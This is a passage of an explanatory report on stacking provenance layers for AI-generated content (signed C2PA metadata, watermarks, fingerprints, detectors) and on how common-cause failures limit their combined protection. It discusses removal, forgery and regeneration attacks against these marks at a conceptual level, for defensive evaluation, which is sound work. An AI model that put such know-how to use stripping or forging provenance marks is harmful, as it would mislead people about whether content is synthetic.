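# When stacked watermarks and AI-content detectors add protection, and when they fail together

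## How AI-generated content is marked and detected

People often cannot tell text, images, audio and video produced by generative AI from human work. Several techniques can help identify AI-generated content or show where it came from, and this report calls each one a layer. Some mark the content as the system produces it. Others compare a suspect item with records of past outputs or search it for traces that generators tend to leave. The main layers are signed metadata, watermarks, fingerprints, logs and passive detectors. Providers increasingly stack two or more of them on the same content because each has well-known ways of failing.

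In a hypothetical example, somebody posts two AI-generated items online about a flood that never happened. One is a picture of a flooded railway station made by a text-to-image model. The other is a chatbot's one-paragraph description of the same flood, about 300 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one).

A layer misses when it fails to identify AI-generated content, and its miss rate is the share of AI-generated items it misses. It raises a false alarm when it flags human-made content as AI-generated, such as a real photograph or a paragraph that a reporter wrote, and its false-alarm rate is the share of human-made items it flags. Forgery is deliberately making content carry, or seem to carry, a mark that does not belong to it, so that a real photograph passes for AI-generated or a fake passes for a camera original.

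### Signed metadata

Metadata is information that a file carries alongside the content, such as the date of a photograph. Anyone can edit it, so a plain "made by AI" tag is only as trustworthy as the people who handle the file. A digital signature makes edits detectable. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content* (Fritz, 2026), written for the European Commission, describes how this works. The image generator computes a hard hash of the picture, a short string that changes if any covered byte of the file changes. It puts the hash in a record with a statement such as "generated by AI, model X, at time Z", and signs the record with a private key that only the provider holds. Anyone with the matching public key can then check who signed the record and whether the picture still matches it.

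The usual format is an open standard written by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. The signed record is called a manifest, and its public name is a Content Credential. When someone uploads the file showing the flooded station to a social network, the network's software can read the manifest, check the signer against a list of trusted signers, recompute the hash and label the post.

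Signed manifests need a generator that attaches them, a key that stays secret and a trust list. The hardest requirement to meet is that every program that handles the file must leave the manifest in place. Fritz notes that a manifest often exceeds 10 kilobytes and is sometimes larger than the media itself, and that many image hosts strip large blocks of metadata to save space.

Once the manifest is gone, the picture looks like any other unsigned file and the layer misses it. If someone edits the pixels and keeps the manifest, the hash no longer matches, so a checker can tell that something changed but not what. False alarms almost always come from people's actions, since a signature does not verify by accident. C2PA does not require anyone to check a signer's statement, so a valid signature can be attached to a false claim. A forger can exploit this or steal a key.

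It is harder to attach a manifest to the paragraph of text. A PDF or Word file has room for one, but a string of characters in a chat window does not. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), the European Union's guide to marking, calls text inside a file format "containerised" and a bare string "free-form". Copying the flood paragraph out of a PDF turns it into free-form text without the manifest.

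### Watermarks

A watermark is an imperceptible signal in the content itself, so it stays with the pixels or words when they are copied. Fritz divides a watermarking system into an embedder that inserts the signal, a key that determines where and how it is inserted, and a detector that looks for it using the same key or a related one.

Some watermarks change the pixel values of a finished picture by amounts too small to see, while others are added earlier. Many image generators start from random noise and refine it step by step into a picture. A watermark called Tree-Ring puts a pattern of concentric rings in the frequencies of that starting noise. Its detector runs the refinement backwards from the finished picture to estimate the starting noise, then checks it for the rings.

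Text has no pixels to shift, so a text watermark works on the choice of words. In a simple form of the red-green scheme, a secret key splits the vocabulary into a green half and a red half before each new token, and the chatbot leans towards green. The detector counts the green tokens, G, among T tokens in all and computes

z = (G − T/2) / (√T / 2)

which is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds what unmarked text would give on average. If 195 of the flood paragraph's 300 tokens are green, z is 5.2, and chance alone would produce such a count less than once in a million paragraphs. Now take a 60-token excerpt with the same proportion of green, 39 out of 60. Its z is only 2.3, a score that unmarked text reaches once or twice in a hundred tries. Short text is hard to watermark for this reason, whatever the cleverness of the scheme.

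A watermark detector therefore returns a score, and its owner must choose a threshold. A lower threshold catches more marked text that someone has edited but also wrongly flags more unmarked text, a tradeoff that signed metadata doesn't have.

Watermarks also need some freedom in the output, which Fritz calls entropy. A chatbot asked for the capital of France has only one good answer, so there is no room for a signal. Text generally offers less freedom than images, audio or video, so current text watermarks can carry only a few bits. An image watermark can hold a model version or a user identifier.

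Enough cropping, compression or redrawing can weaken the picture's watermark until the detector misses it, and rewording can do the same to the paragraph's. A watermark that survives small edits is also easier to forge. If someone changes the name of the station in the flood paragraph, the detector still attributes the whole paragraph to the chatbot, including the name it never wrote. Some forgers can also learn the pattern from marked examples, without needing the key. Detection also works only if the generator's maker adds a watermark in the first place.

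### Fingerprints and logs

A fingerprint is also a hash, but the provider computes it from how the content looks or sounds, so a slightly altered copy gives nearly the same string. A simple version shrinks the picture of the flooded station to a small grid of grey squares and records whether each square is lighter than its neighbour. The provider stores the result in a database and adds nothing to the picture. A checker then computes the fingerprint of a suspect file and looks for a near match in the database. A log serves the same purpose but stores the outputs themselves, usually text, and the provider searches it for the flood paragraph.

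Both methods need a registry, someone to maintain it, and a checker who knows which provider to ask. They miss any content that the registry never held or no longer holds. This can be a lot of content, because Bontcheva and colleagues require providers who use these methods to limit how long they keep the data and to give users control over what they log. An altered copy can also differ too much from the stored original to match. Logs are more vulnerable to this, since a reworded paragraph no longer matches word for word.

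False alarms arise when two different pictures happen to have similar fingerprints, or when a paragraph consists of stock phrases that a chatbot has also produced. Someone can also abuse the registry by asking a chatbot to repeat a reporter's own paragraph. The registry will then list the reporter's words as machine output. A later check would correctly find a match, but it would be wrong to conclude that the chatbot wrote the paragraph.

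### Passive detectors

A passive detector is a classifier, a program that developers train on many human-made and AI-generated examples to score new items. For the image of the flooded station, it may pick up regularities that the generator leaves in the pixels, and for the paragraph, how predictable the wording is. It doesn't look for a mark or consult a registry, and it needs no help from the generator's developer, so it is the only one of the five layers that can assess output from an uncooperative source.

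Detection without watermarks has a weakness: it relies on unintended statistical differences between AI-generated and human-made content. Fritz warns that these differences become harder to find as models improve. A detector can miss the output of a new generator it has never seen, and it can mistake a person's plain, regular prose for AI text. There is no watermark to forge, but someone can still process a real photograph until the detector classifies it as synthetic.

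Sources in this field use the word "fingerprinting" in different ways. Bontcheva and colleagues use it for looking up perceptual hashes in a database, and call passive detection "forensic detection". Fritz, writing for the same Commission, puts fingerprinting in the same category as passive detection, but also cites research that uses the word for a watermark built into a model's parameters. Readers therefore need to know which of these three meanings is intended before they can interpret a claim about fingerprinting's reliability.

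### Why the rules ask for two layers

Signed metadata can record exact, detailed information about a file's origin, but it is easy to remove. A watermark is harder to remove, but it carries less information and its detection is probabilistic. Combining the two is a natural choice, and European law now pushes providers toward it.

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative systems to mark their output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. The Code of Practice of 10 June 2026 sets out technical measures for meeting these requirements. It assumes that no single technique yet meets all four for content that can circulate online, so it asks for both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, at a minimum, as machine-readable layers on images, audio, video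 and containerised text. The international press standards body IPTC notes that only C2PA fits the Code's description of the metadata, although the Code doesn't name C2PA.

A provider may use a single technique if it can prove to the authorities that the technique performs equally well. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) interprets the rule as still requiring two layers in practice. There is also an exception for closed physical products whose output cannot leave the device.

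Free-form text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark above 200 tokens and no mark below that. The flood paragraph therefore needs one mark in a chat window and two in a PDF. Bontcheva and colleagues concede that the watermark may be less reliable on free-form text, and they let providers restrict the watermark detector to verified experts such as journalists and researchers. Fingerprinting and logging are optional and never suffice alone. Passive detectors are also optional, because the drafters did not consider them mature enough to meet the Act's standards.

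The duties in Article 50 are binding, and the European Commission has accepted the voluntary Code as an adequate way to show compliance. Providers who don't follow it must satisfy the authorities case by case. According to the European Commission (2026), about 190 organisations had signed the Code by the end of July 2026. Signatories to the part on marking include Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* that Anthropic also signed and began watermarking the output of its Claude models worldwide.

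The marking duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026, and violations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their watermark detectors interoperable, for example through a shared detector or a public signal in the content that indicates which detector to use. Until then, according to IPTC, a fact-checker with a suspect picture has to upload it to one provider's checker after another.

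Bontcheva and colleagues ask for marking and detection that together "maintain intended performance levels under varying conditions". These conditions include ordinary processing, such as recompression, screenshots, cropping, paraphrasing, repeated translation, and printing and rescanning a picture. Providers must also assess deliberate attacks, including removing marks, copying them, and regenerating content by passing it through a generative model or neural codec that rebuilds it with nearly the same appearance or sound. The whole requirement applies only "to the extent technically feasible", and the Code gives no figure for an acceptable miss rate or false-alarm rate.

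The Code also judges the layers "holistically across all marking techniques employed rather than for each technique individually". This is sensible in one respect, because a manifest isn't expected to survive a screenshot and the watermark is meant to work when the manifest is lost. But a good overall score can hide how much each layer contributes. If nearly all detections depend on the watermark once files have been heavily altered, the provider effectively has only one layer in the situations that matter. No measure in the Code calls for providers to report how often their layers fail together.

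California's requirement is more strictly worded but gives less detail on how to meet it. The state's AI Transparency Act took effect in August 2026, and the legislature rewrote it on 30 September through SB 1000, which applied immediately. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that the rewrite removed the threshold of one million monthly users, so the Act now covers much smaller providers. The version of the Act that CalMatters (2026) publishes requires images, video and audio to carry a hidden disclosure that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with". The requirement does not cover text, and here too it applies only as far as is "technically feasible".

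The Act does not specify a number of layers. It calls for the disclosure to convey the provider, the system's version, the time and a unique identifier, directly or through a link. A manifest easily holds all of this but is easy to strip, while a watermark is harder to strip but may have room for little more than the identifier. A provider that takes the wording seriously will probably combine them, much as in Europe. It is less certain that any combination is "extraordinarily difficult" to remove. The bill's author, Senator Becker, conceded in a statement in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) that some marking methods cannot yet withstand adversaries, or even certain routine changes such as file compression.

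A second layer protects against some changes to a file but not others. A screenshot of the flooded station is a new file without the old manifest, but its pixels may well still carry the watermark. An AI tool that redraws the whole picture also produces a new file, but it replaces the pixels too, so both layers can fail together. Reliability engineers measure this overlap with the beta factor, the fraction of a layer's failures in which the other layers fail too. The value of a second mark therefore depends on whether it fails for different reasons from the first.

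## What common-cause failure does to the arithmetic of layers

Suppose a provider puts three layers on the picture of the flooded station, and each misses 10% of AI-generated pictures on its own. Any one layer is enough to identify the picture, so the stack misses only when all three miss. If the layers fail independently, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the others' chances of missing, the joint miss rate is the product of the three rates, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%. Much of the appeal of stacking comes from this multiplication, which seems to turn three mediocre layers into an excellent one.

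Engineers have long applied the same rule to redundant machinery, where it can badly underestimate the chance of failure. Zio (2025) asks how many parallel components are needed to keep the chance of total failure below one in ten billion, if each component fails 20% of the time. The multiplication rule gives fifteen. But if all the components run off one power supply, and the supply fails with probability 1 in 100,000, the system fails at least that often, however many components it has. That is about 300,000 times the rate calculated for fifteen components.

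In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider ten AI safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if their failures coincide perfectly. Real layers usually fall between these extremes, so a provider needs a way to describe how much their failures overlap.

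### The beta factor

The beta factor comes from the simplest such model, which the engineer Karl Fleming proposed in 1975 for the safety systems of nuclear reactors. In the model, every failure outside the shared fraction β strikes one component only. For layers with miss rate Q, the shared part is βQ and the separate part is (1 − β)Q. All n layers miss an item if a shared cause affects it, or if n separate misses happen to coincide. Adding the two probabilities gives

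P(all n miss) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)^n

The result is approximate because a few items are counted in both terms. With Q = 0.1, β = 0.2 and n = 3, it is 0.02 + 0.08³, or about 2.05%, which is about twenty times the rate if the layers failed independently.

The table gives the share of items that every layer misses when each layer alone misses 10%.

| Number of layers | Independent layers | β = 0.05 | β = 0.2 |
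|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.40% | 2.64% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.59% | 2.05% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.51% | 2.00% |
| No limit | 0% | 0.5% | 2% |

The term βQ does not contain n, so adding layers cannot bring the joint miss rate below it. With β = 0.2, a second layer helps a lot, a third helps a little and a fourth is almost useless. A provider in this position would do better to reduce the overlap than to add more layers. Two layers with a β of 0.1 together miss 1.81%, a lower rate than any number of layers can reach with a β of 0.2.

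In Fleming's model, a shared cause defeats every layer or none. The alpha-factor model also allows for partial failures. *A Robust Bayesian Approach to Modelling Epistemic Uncertainty in Common-Cause Failure Models* (Troffaes, Walter and Kelly, 2013) defines the alpha factor α_j as the fraction of failure events that involve exactly j of the k components. Estimating these fractions requires data that engineers seldom have. In an example it discusses, a system of four components has had 36 failure events, of which 35 involved one component and one involved two. All four have never been seen to fail together, and estimates of how often that happens range from about 0.1% to 2.5% of events, depending on the analyst's initial statistical assumptions.

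Unlike people who run reactors, people who test watermarks can cause as many failures as they like. They can process thousands of marked pictures and count how often all the layers miss the same one. They need to measure this for the whole stack, because the rates at which pairs of layers fail together don't determine how often all of them do. If three layers each miss 10% of pictures and every pair misses 2% together, all three may miss anything from 0 to 2% together. In *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, Lagos and Ávila (2026) calibrated 31 different failure models to the same pairwise beta factor.

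### Items that are hard for every layer

Separate teams working without contact can still produce layers whose failures are not independent. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved this for N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system adopts the majority's answer, in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. The mathematics applies to layers with little change.

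They started from the difficulty of each input, θ(x), the probability that a version chosen at random fails on input x. For layers, θ(x) is the probability that a layer misses item x. Once the item is fixed, two separately built layers miss it independently, with probability θ(x)². But a provider doesn't know which item will come next and has to average over all of them. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, write the result in a form that is easy to read:

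P(both miss) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The multiplication rule would give the squared mean. A variance is never negative, so two layers of this kind miss together at least as often as the rule predicts. They fail independently only if all items that can occur are equally difficult.

Layers can be independent on each item and still be dependent overall, because some items are harder than others. Two students who sit an exam in separate rooms tend to lose marks on the same questions for this reason. Once one layer has missed a picture, the picture is more likely to be a hard one, so the next layer is more likely to miss it too.

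The effect can be very large when someone attacks a small part of the content. Imagine that 90% of items receive only ordinary handling, and each layer misses 2% of those. Attackers have processed the other 10%, and each layer misses 92% of those. The overall miss rate of each layer is

0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.92 = 0.11

or 11%. For three layers, the multiplication rule predicts a joint miss rate of 0.11³, about 0.13%. The true figure is

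0.9 × 0.02³ + 0.1 × 0.92³ ≈ 0.078

or 7.8%, almost sixty times as much. Nearly all of it comes from the attacked items. A single layer misses 11%, two miss 8.5% and three miss 7.8%, so the extra layers achieve very little. Even ten layers would miss 4.3%.

Short text can also make layers fail together, even without an attack. The 60-token excerpt from the flood paragraph is too short for one statistical watermark, and a second watermark from another team or a passive detector would be limited to the same few words.

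### Twenty-seven programs

Eckhardt and Lee had almost no data on how difficulty varies in practice. Knight and Leveson supplied some in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to read simulated radar echoes, check fifteen conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students could consult any books but could not consult each other.

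Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, because a shared set could have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on one million more cases and compared their output with that of a reference program that had already gone through several million tests.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst got more than 99% of the cases right. Yet at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. The excess is about 100 standard deviations, too large for chance to be a plausible explanation. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

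Contact between classmates doesn't explain it either, because in the preliminary analysis every shared fault turned up at both universities. The students had found the same things hard. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. This can be done by measuring an angle, but the answer is yes at both 0 and 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Shared mistakes didn't always cause so many joint failures. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, but this made two or more programs fail on the same case only eight times.

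The overlap in failures varied widely between pairs of programs. One Virginia program failed on 323 cases, and one Irvine program failed on all of them too. Another Irvine program failed on 260 cases, none of which caused a failure in any Virginia program. An average beta factor for all 27 programs would have hidden this variation, which matters to anyone choosing two programs to combine.

Littlewood and colleagues point out that Knight and Leveson also calculated how every possible trio of programs in their experiment would have performed under majority voting. The average trio was about ten times as reliable as the average single program, although some trios were considerably worse than some single programs. Critics have often gone too far by citing the experiment as a reason not to use several versions at all. In another experiment, with professional programmers working to commercial standards,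 a second version masked about 70% of the first version's failures, a much smaller gain than independent failures would give with good programs.

Knight and Leveson were careful about how far to generalise, since they had tested only one problem, with programs of at most about a thousand lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Watermarks and detectors are a different kind of software, so the tenfold excess is not an estimate for them. But the experiment does show that separate development is poor evidence of independence. Two companies may build their watermarks without speaking to each other, and both watermarks may still be vulnerable to the same operation.

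### Layers that differ on purpose

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that the same inputs are hard for every version. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped this assumption and let teams use deliberately different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θ_A for one and θ_B for the other, and the joint miss rate becomes

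P(both miss) = (mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when the items that are hard for one layer tend to be easy for the other, and the pair then does better than it would if the layers failed independently.

Signed metadata and a watermark could together miss fewer copies than the multiplication rule predicts if ordinary handling tends to damage only one of them at a time. Suppose half of all copies pass through websites that sometimes drop the manifest but hardly touch the pixels. The metadata layer misses 20% of these copies and the watermark misses 2%. The other half pass through editing programs that preserve the manifest but change the picture a good deal, and the two rates are reversed. Each layer misses 11% of all copies, so the multiplication rule predicts that both will miss 1.2%. If they fail independently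 within each half, both miss only 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.4%.

In the earlier example, two layers that each had an 11% miss rate missed 8.5% together. Another pair with the same individual rates could miss 0.4% together, a more than twentyfold difference, so you can't work out the joint miss rate from the individual rates alone.

Aircraft designers reduce the risk of shared failures by fitting instruments that measure speed or altitude by different physical principles. Combining signed metadata with a watermark is fairly similar, since the metadata is a block of data in the file and the watermark is in the pixels. Two watermarks in the same image are more likely to fail together because both depend on the same pixels.

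Testing can also make layers that started out different more alike. Popov and Littlewood's *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in debugging, which makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions less diverse. Watermark developers could run into the same problem. If two teams harden their watermarks against the same standard list of crops and compressions, the remaining failures in both watermarks will mostly come from whatever the list left out.

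### When an attacker chooses the shared cause

Reliability theory developed around accidental failures, such as a power supply that fails and brings down the components behind it. A person who wants to pass off the image of the flooded station as a real photograph deliberately looks for an operation that defeats every layer, so the theory needs some adjustment before it applies here.

Eckhardt and Lee averaged difficulty over a stable stream of inputs, like those a program receives in normal use, but attackers choose the hardest items or create them. In the example with 10% attacked content, the joint miss rate is 7.8% across all content but 78% for the attacked items. If the attack becomes popular and the attacked share rises to 20%, the overall joint miss rate doubles to about 15.6%, even though the layers haven't changed.

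So a beta factor is specific to both the layers and the operation applied to them. Signed metadata and a watermark may have a low beta factor for screenshots and one close to 1 for regeneration. An estimate based on past accidents puts no upper limit on the beta factor for a new attack.

In *Redundancy and diversity in security*, Littlewood and Strigini (2004) concluded that some basic insights from reliability modelling apply to security, in areas such as intrusion detection. Defenders can still reasonably use probability to express their uncertainty about who will attack, which tool the attacker will use and how well it will work, but they cannot treat the attacker's choice as a random draw.

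A more ambitious idea, also from computer security, is to build the components so that no single attack can work on all of them. In *N-Variant Systems*, Cox, Evans and colleagues run several automatically diversified variants of a program on the same input and monitor them for differences in behaviour. An attacker has to compromise every variant at once with that one input. If the variants share no exploitable weakness, a class of attacks becomes impossible.

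Layers on a file give weaker protection than this, even if they have no weakness in common. Attackers can take their time with a copy of the picture on their own computers. They can strip the manifest, then work on the watermark, and nobody is monitoring the file between the two steps. Pictures with a watermark and no manifest are also common, so the mismatch doesn't reveal the attack. At best, separate weaknesses make removal take more work, because the attacker has to defeat each layer separately.

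### The sum or the maximum

This suggests judging a stack by how hard it is to defeat. *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, by Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini, also models the effort an adversary must make against redundant and diverse systems. For marked content, removing a layer takes computing time, skill and money. Any damage to the content also counts, because a forger can't use a ruined picture.

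Suppose an attacker needs at least effort E_A to defeat layer A alone and E_B to defeat layer B alone. Defeating both takes at least the larger of the two, and normally no more than E_A + E_B, because the attacker can defeat one layer and then the other. The total is close to the sum if the layers need different operations. If the operation that defeats the tougher layer also defeats the other, the total is only the larger of the two, and the weaker layer adds no protection.

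Suppose one watermark takes 10 units of effort to remove and another takes 8. Removing both takes 18 units if the attacker has to deal with them separately, but only 10 if one operation defeats both. If signed metadata replaces the second watermark, the stack takes about 10 units to defeat in either case, because metadata takes almost no effort to strip.

That second comparison applies to the European Code's combination of signed metadata and a watermark. The metadata adds almost no difficulty for a determined attacker, however different its design is from the watermark's. It is still worth including because it carries a detailed record when it survives and provides protection when ordinary handling has damaged the watermark.

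The total cost of two removals can exceed the sum of their separate costs in one case. Each removal alone may leave the picture looking acceptable while the two together visibly damage it, so the attacker has to find a gentler and perhaps more expensive method. Costs can also fall sharply once somebody has built a tool, since the first attacker may need weeks of skilled work while later ones only need to download it. Anyone estimating removal cost should therefore specify whether the figure covers developing the attack or only running it on one more file.

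### The conditional miss rate

Costs of this kind are hard to measure directly. It is much easier to apply an attack to a large set of marked items, record each layer's result on every item, and look at the items that layer A has missed. The share of these that layer B misses as well is B's conditional miss rate. For an attack a, it is

m(B | A, a) = (items that both A and B miss under a) ÷ (items that A misses under a)

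Multiplying this by A's own miss rate under the same attack gives the joint miss rate, with no assumption about independence.

Suppose a tester applies one attack to 1,000 marked pictures. Layer A misses 400 and layer B misses 300. With these totals, the number of pictures that both layers miss could be anywhere from 0 to 300.

| Pictures that both miss | B's conditional miss rate | Joint miss rate | Interpretation |
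|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 2% | Better than independence |
| 120 | 30% | 12% | Independent |
| 300 | 75% | 30% | A adds nothing to B |

If the conditional rate is well above B's ordinary miss rate under the same attack, which is 30% here, the layers share a weakness.

The tester should do the calculation in both directions. When both layers miss the same 300 pictures, B catches 100 that A misses, but A catches none that B misses. Knight and Leveson's most closely matched pair of programs shows the same asymmetry. The Irvine program failed on all 323 cases that the Virginia program failed on, but the Virginia program failed on only 35% of the 936 cases that the Irvine program failed on. With three or more layers, the tester needs each new layer's miss rate on the items that all the earlier layers missed.

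Conditional miss rates help to decide whether the effort needed to defeat a stack is the sum of the efforts needed to defeat each layer or only the maximum. The tester runs the easiest known attack on the layer that is harder to remove, then checks whether the other layer catches the items on which the attack succeeded. If the other layer misses nearly all of them too, the attacker has defeated it with no extra effort, and the effort for the whole stack is the maximum. If it still catches most of them, the attacker has to do something more. One easy attack that defeats both layers is enough to prove that the second layer adds no effort, but failing to find one after trying many attacks doesn't prove that none exists.

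Testers should also report each attack separately. In the example with ordinary and attacked items, the second layer misses 2% of the ordinary items that the first missed and 92% of the attacked ones. Pooling them gives a conditional miss rate of 77%, which describes neither group and would change if the tester had included more attacked items. Pooling mild and severe versions of one attack can cause the same problem, so testers should also hold the attack's strength and each detector's threshold constant.

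Nuclear engineers have been moving in a similar direction. *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) examines a way of estimating common-cause parameters that explicitly accounts for the causes of failure. Analysts at the US nuclear regulator also adjust the probability of a common-cause failure when a deficiency at a plant could have affected all the redundant components in a system.

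The conditional miss rate is estimated only from the items that layer A missed, so the sample can be very small. If A misses five pictures out of 1,000 and B catches all five, B's measured conditional miss rate is zero, but a true rate as high as 45% would be consistent with that result at the 95% confidence level. Testing more pictures, or concentrating on attacks that often defeat A, would give a useful number of misses.

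If nobody has measured how often two layers miss together, their separate miss rates give only a range. Layers that miss 40% and 30% under some attack may both miss the same content anywhere from 0 to 30% of the time. According to *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), nuclear regulators in the United States require applicants to analyse the diversity of a digital reactor shutdown system and show that they have identified and dealt with its vulnerabilities to common-cause failure. Industry guidance is to assume that a shared software fault disables the entire system and calculate the consequences. Bao and colleagues object that this can underestimate the safety of a well-designed plant.

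The equivalent assumption for marked content would be that a stack performs no better than its best layer, which here has a 30% miss rate. This would sometimes underrate a good combination, but a provider who thinks so can run the test and publish the conditional miss rate.

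## Metadata, watermark and fingerprint when a file is re-encoded

A provider can link its layers as well as stack them, so that if one is lost, another can be used to find a replacement. The main design of this kind is the durable Content Credential, which combines signed metadata, a watermark and a fingerprint (Collomosse and Parsons, 2024, *To Authenticity, and Beyond!*). Collomosse and Parsons both work for Adobe, which fingerprints many millions of images from its Firefly generator every day so that it can recover lost manifests.

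The design works well when metadata is lost, but less well when software re-encodes the image, which changes the file's bytes while leaving the image looking the same. Content platforms often strip metadata from uploaded files and re-encode them.

### How a durable credential works

*Durable Content Credentials*, an explainer from the Content Authenticity Initiative, the Adobe-led group that promotes the standard, describes how to make a durable credential. The generator embeds a watermark in the picture of the flooded station, containing a short identifier and an indication of where the manifest will be stored. It then computes a fingerprint of the picture, writes the identifier and the fingerprint into the manifest, and signs it. It attaches the manifest to the file and saves a copy in a manifest store, a server-side database. The generator has to embed the watermark before signing, because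 adding it afterward would change the pixels and the hard hash would no longer match.

Suppose a social network then removes the manifest. Collomosse and Parsons describe how a browser extension could recover it:

1. The extension finds no manifest, but it detects the watermark and reads the identifier.
2. It looks up the identifier in an index, which returns the address of the right manifest store.
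3. It downloads the stored manifest.
4. It computes the picture's fingerprint and compares it with the one in the manifest.
5. If they match, it displays the manifest's contents next to the picture.

The extension must also verify the manifest's signature before it displays anything. The fingerprint comparison guards against a watermark copied from another picture, since the copied identifier would lead to a manifest for a picture that looks different. A watermark is too small to hold a digital signature, so the design keeps the fingerprint in the manifest, where the provider's signature protects it.

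A fingerprint could find the stored manifest without a watermark, but a browser would then have to send a query for every picture that lacks a manifest. Collomosse and Parsons object that this scales badly and raises privacy concerns. The browser also couldn't tell whether a picture had lost its manifest or never had one. With a watermark, the browser can check this on the user's own machine and know when a lookup is worthwhile.

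The watermark must be read almost perfectly, because a wrong identifier won't retrieve the file's metadata. Adobe's open-source watermark, TrustMark, holds 100 bits. The configuration that Collomosse and Parsons describe uses 28 of them for error correction, which lets the decoder repair up to four wrong bits and leaves 72 for the identifier. On their benchmark, TrustMark recovered 96% of bits on average, or four errors per 100 bits, the most the decoder can repair.

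How often the lookup fails depends on how the wrong bits are spread across pictures, not just on the 96% average. If each bit had an independent 4% chance of being wrong, about 37% of pictures would have five or more errors and fail. If nine pictures in ten came through perfectly and the tenth kept only 60% of its bits, the average would also be 96%, but only 10% would fail. The reported spread between pictures is wide, which fits the second case better. Collomosse and Parsons don't give separate figures for recompression, cropping or screenshots, so their benchmark can't supply a miss rate for any of them.

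### Which bytes the hard hash covers

Platforms destroy the manifest more often than any other layer. Collomosse and Parsons wrote in 2024 that all social media sites routinely stripped C2PA metadata. At about the same time, the Content Authenticity Initiative's *The three pillars of provenance that make up durable Content Credentials* called the practice "still common", although LinkedIn and TikTok had adopted the standard. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), states only that some sites remove metadata on upload. None of the three sources gives a measured rate.

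Young and colleagues also report how several platforms handled one picture that carried a manifest. LinkedIn displayed the credential automatically, while Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube showed an AI label after the user opted into one. This doesn't show whether those four platforms removed the manifest or ignored it.

Once a checker has recovered a stored manifest, it can test whether the file still matches the hard hash, which depends on the bytes the hash covers. Under the December 2025 version of C2PA's *Content Credentials* technical specification, the hash covers the whole file except for ranges that the signer lists as excluded. The signer excludes the manifest because a manifest cannot contain a hash of itself. The signer may also exclude other metadata, such as the EXIF block where cameras record time and place, but C2PA advises hashing it where possible to protect it from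 tampering.

Following this advice makes the hash easier to break, because the hash then covers more of the file. If a platform removes only the manifest from the flooded station image, every hashed byte remains and the hash can still match. But if the platform removes all the metadata, a hash that covers the EXIF block will fail even though no pixel has changed.

Even when a file has lost only its manifest, the checker has to put the manifest back, or allow for the gap, before it computes the hash, because the stored record describes the file's layout with the manifest in place. For MP4 video, the hash also covers the position of each top-level block in the file.

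Recompressing a picture as a lower-quality JPEG rewrites the image data, so the hash no longer matches, however similar the two versions look. The watermark and the fingerprint have a good chance of surviving because their designers trained them on simulated resizing, format changes and losses of quality.

A cropped screenshot doesn't match the hash either, and part of the picture is missing. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative, the best watermarks can withstand cropping. Cropping is more of a problem for fingerprints, which Young and colleagues note can't recognise a shared component unless the two files are very similar as a whole.

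The table shows what happens to the flooded station file under each kind of handling. The watermark and fingerprint entries are based on what their designers expect, not on measured survival rates.

| What happens to the file | Attached manifest | Watermark | Fingerprint | Hard hash in the stored manifest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Valid | Readable | Matches | Matches |
| A platform removes only the manifest | Gone | Readable | Matches | Matches |
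| A platform removes all metadata | Gone | Readable | Matches | Fails if it covers other metadata |
| A platform strips and recompresses the picture | Gone | Probably readable | Probably matches | Fails |
| Someone takes a cropped screenshot | Gone | Possibly readable | Fails if the crop is large | Fails |

### Microsoft's sixty combinations

Young and colleagues worked through what a checker should conclude from each combination of surviving and missing layers. They assumed favourable conditions, in which the provider generates and signs the content in a secure cloud service, uses all three methods, and keeps databases linking every watermark identifier and fingerprint to its manifest.

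The attached manifest can be present with a matching hash, present with a hash that doesn't match, or absent. The watermark has five possible states. A checker may detect it and find a stored manifest whose hash matches the file, find one whose hash doesn't match, or find no stored manifest. The checker may also be unable to reach the service, or fail to detect a watermark. The fingerprint has the same five states.

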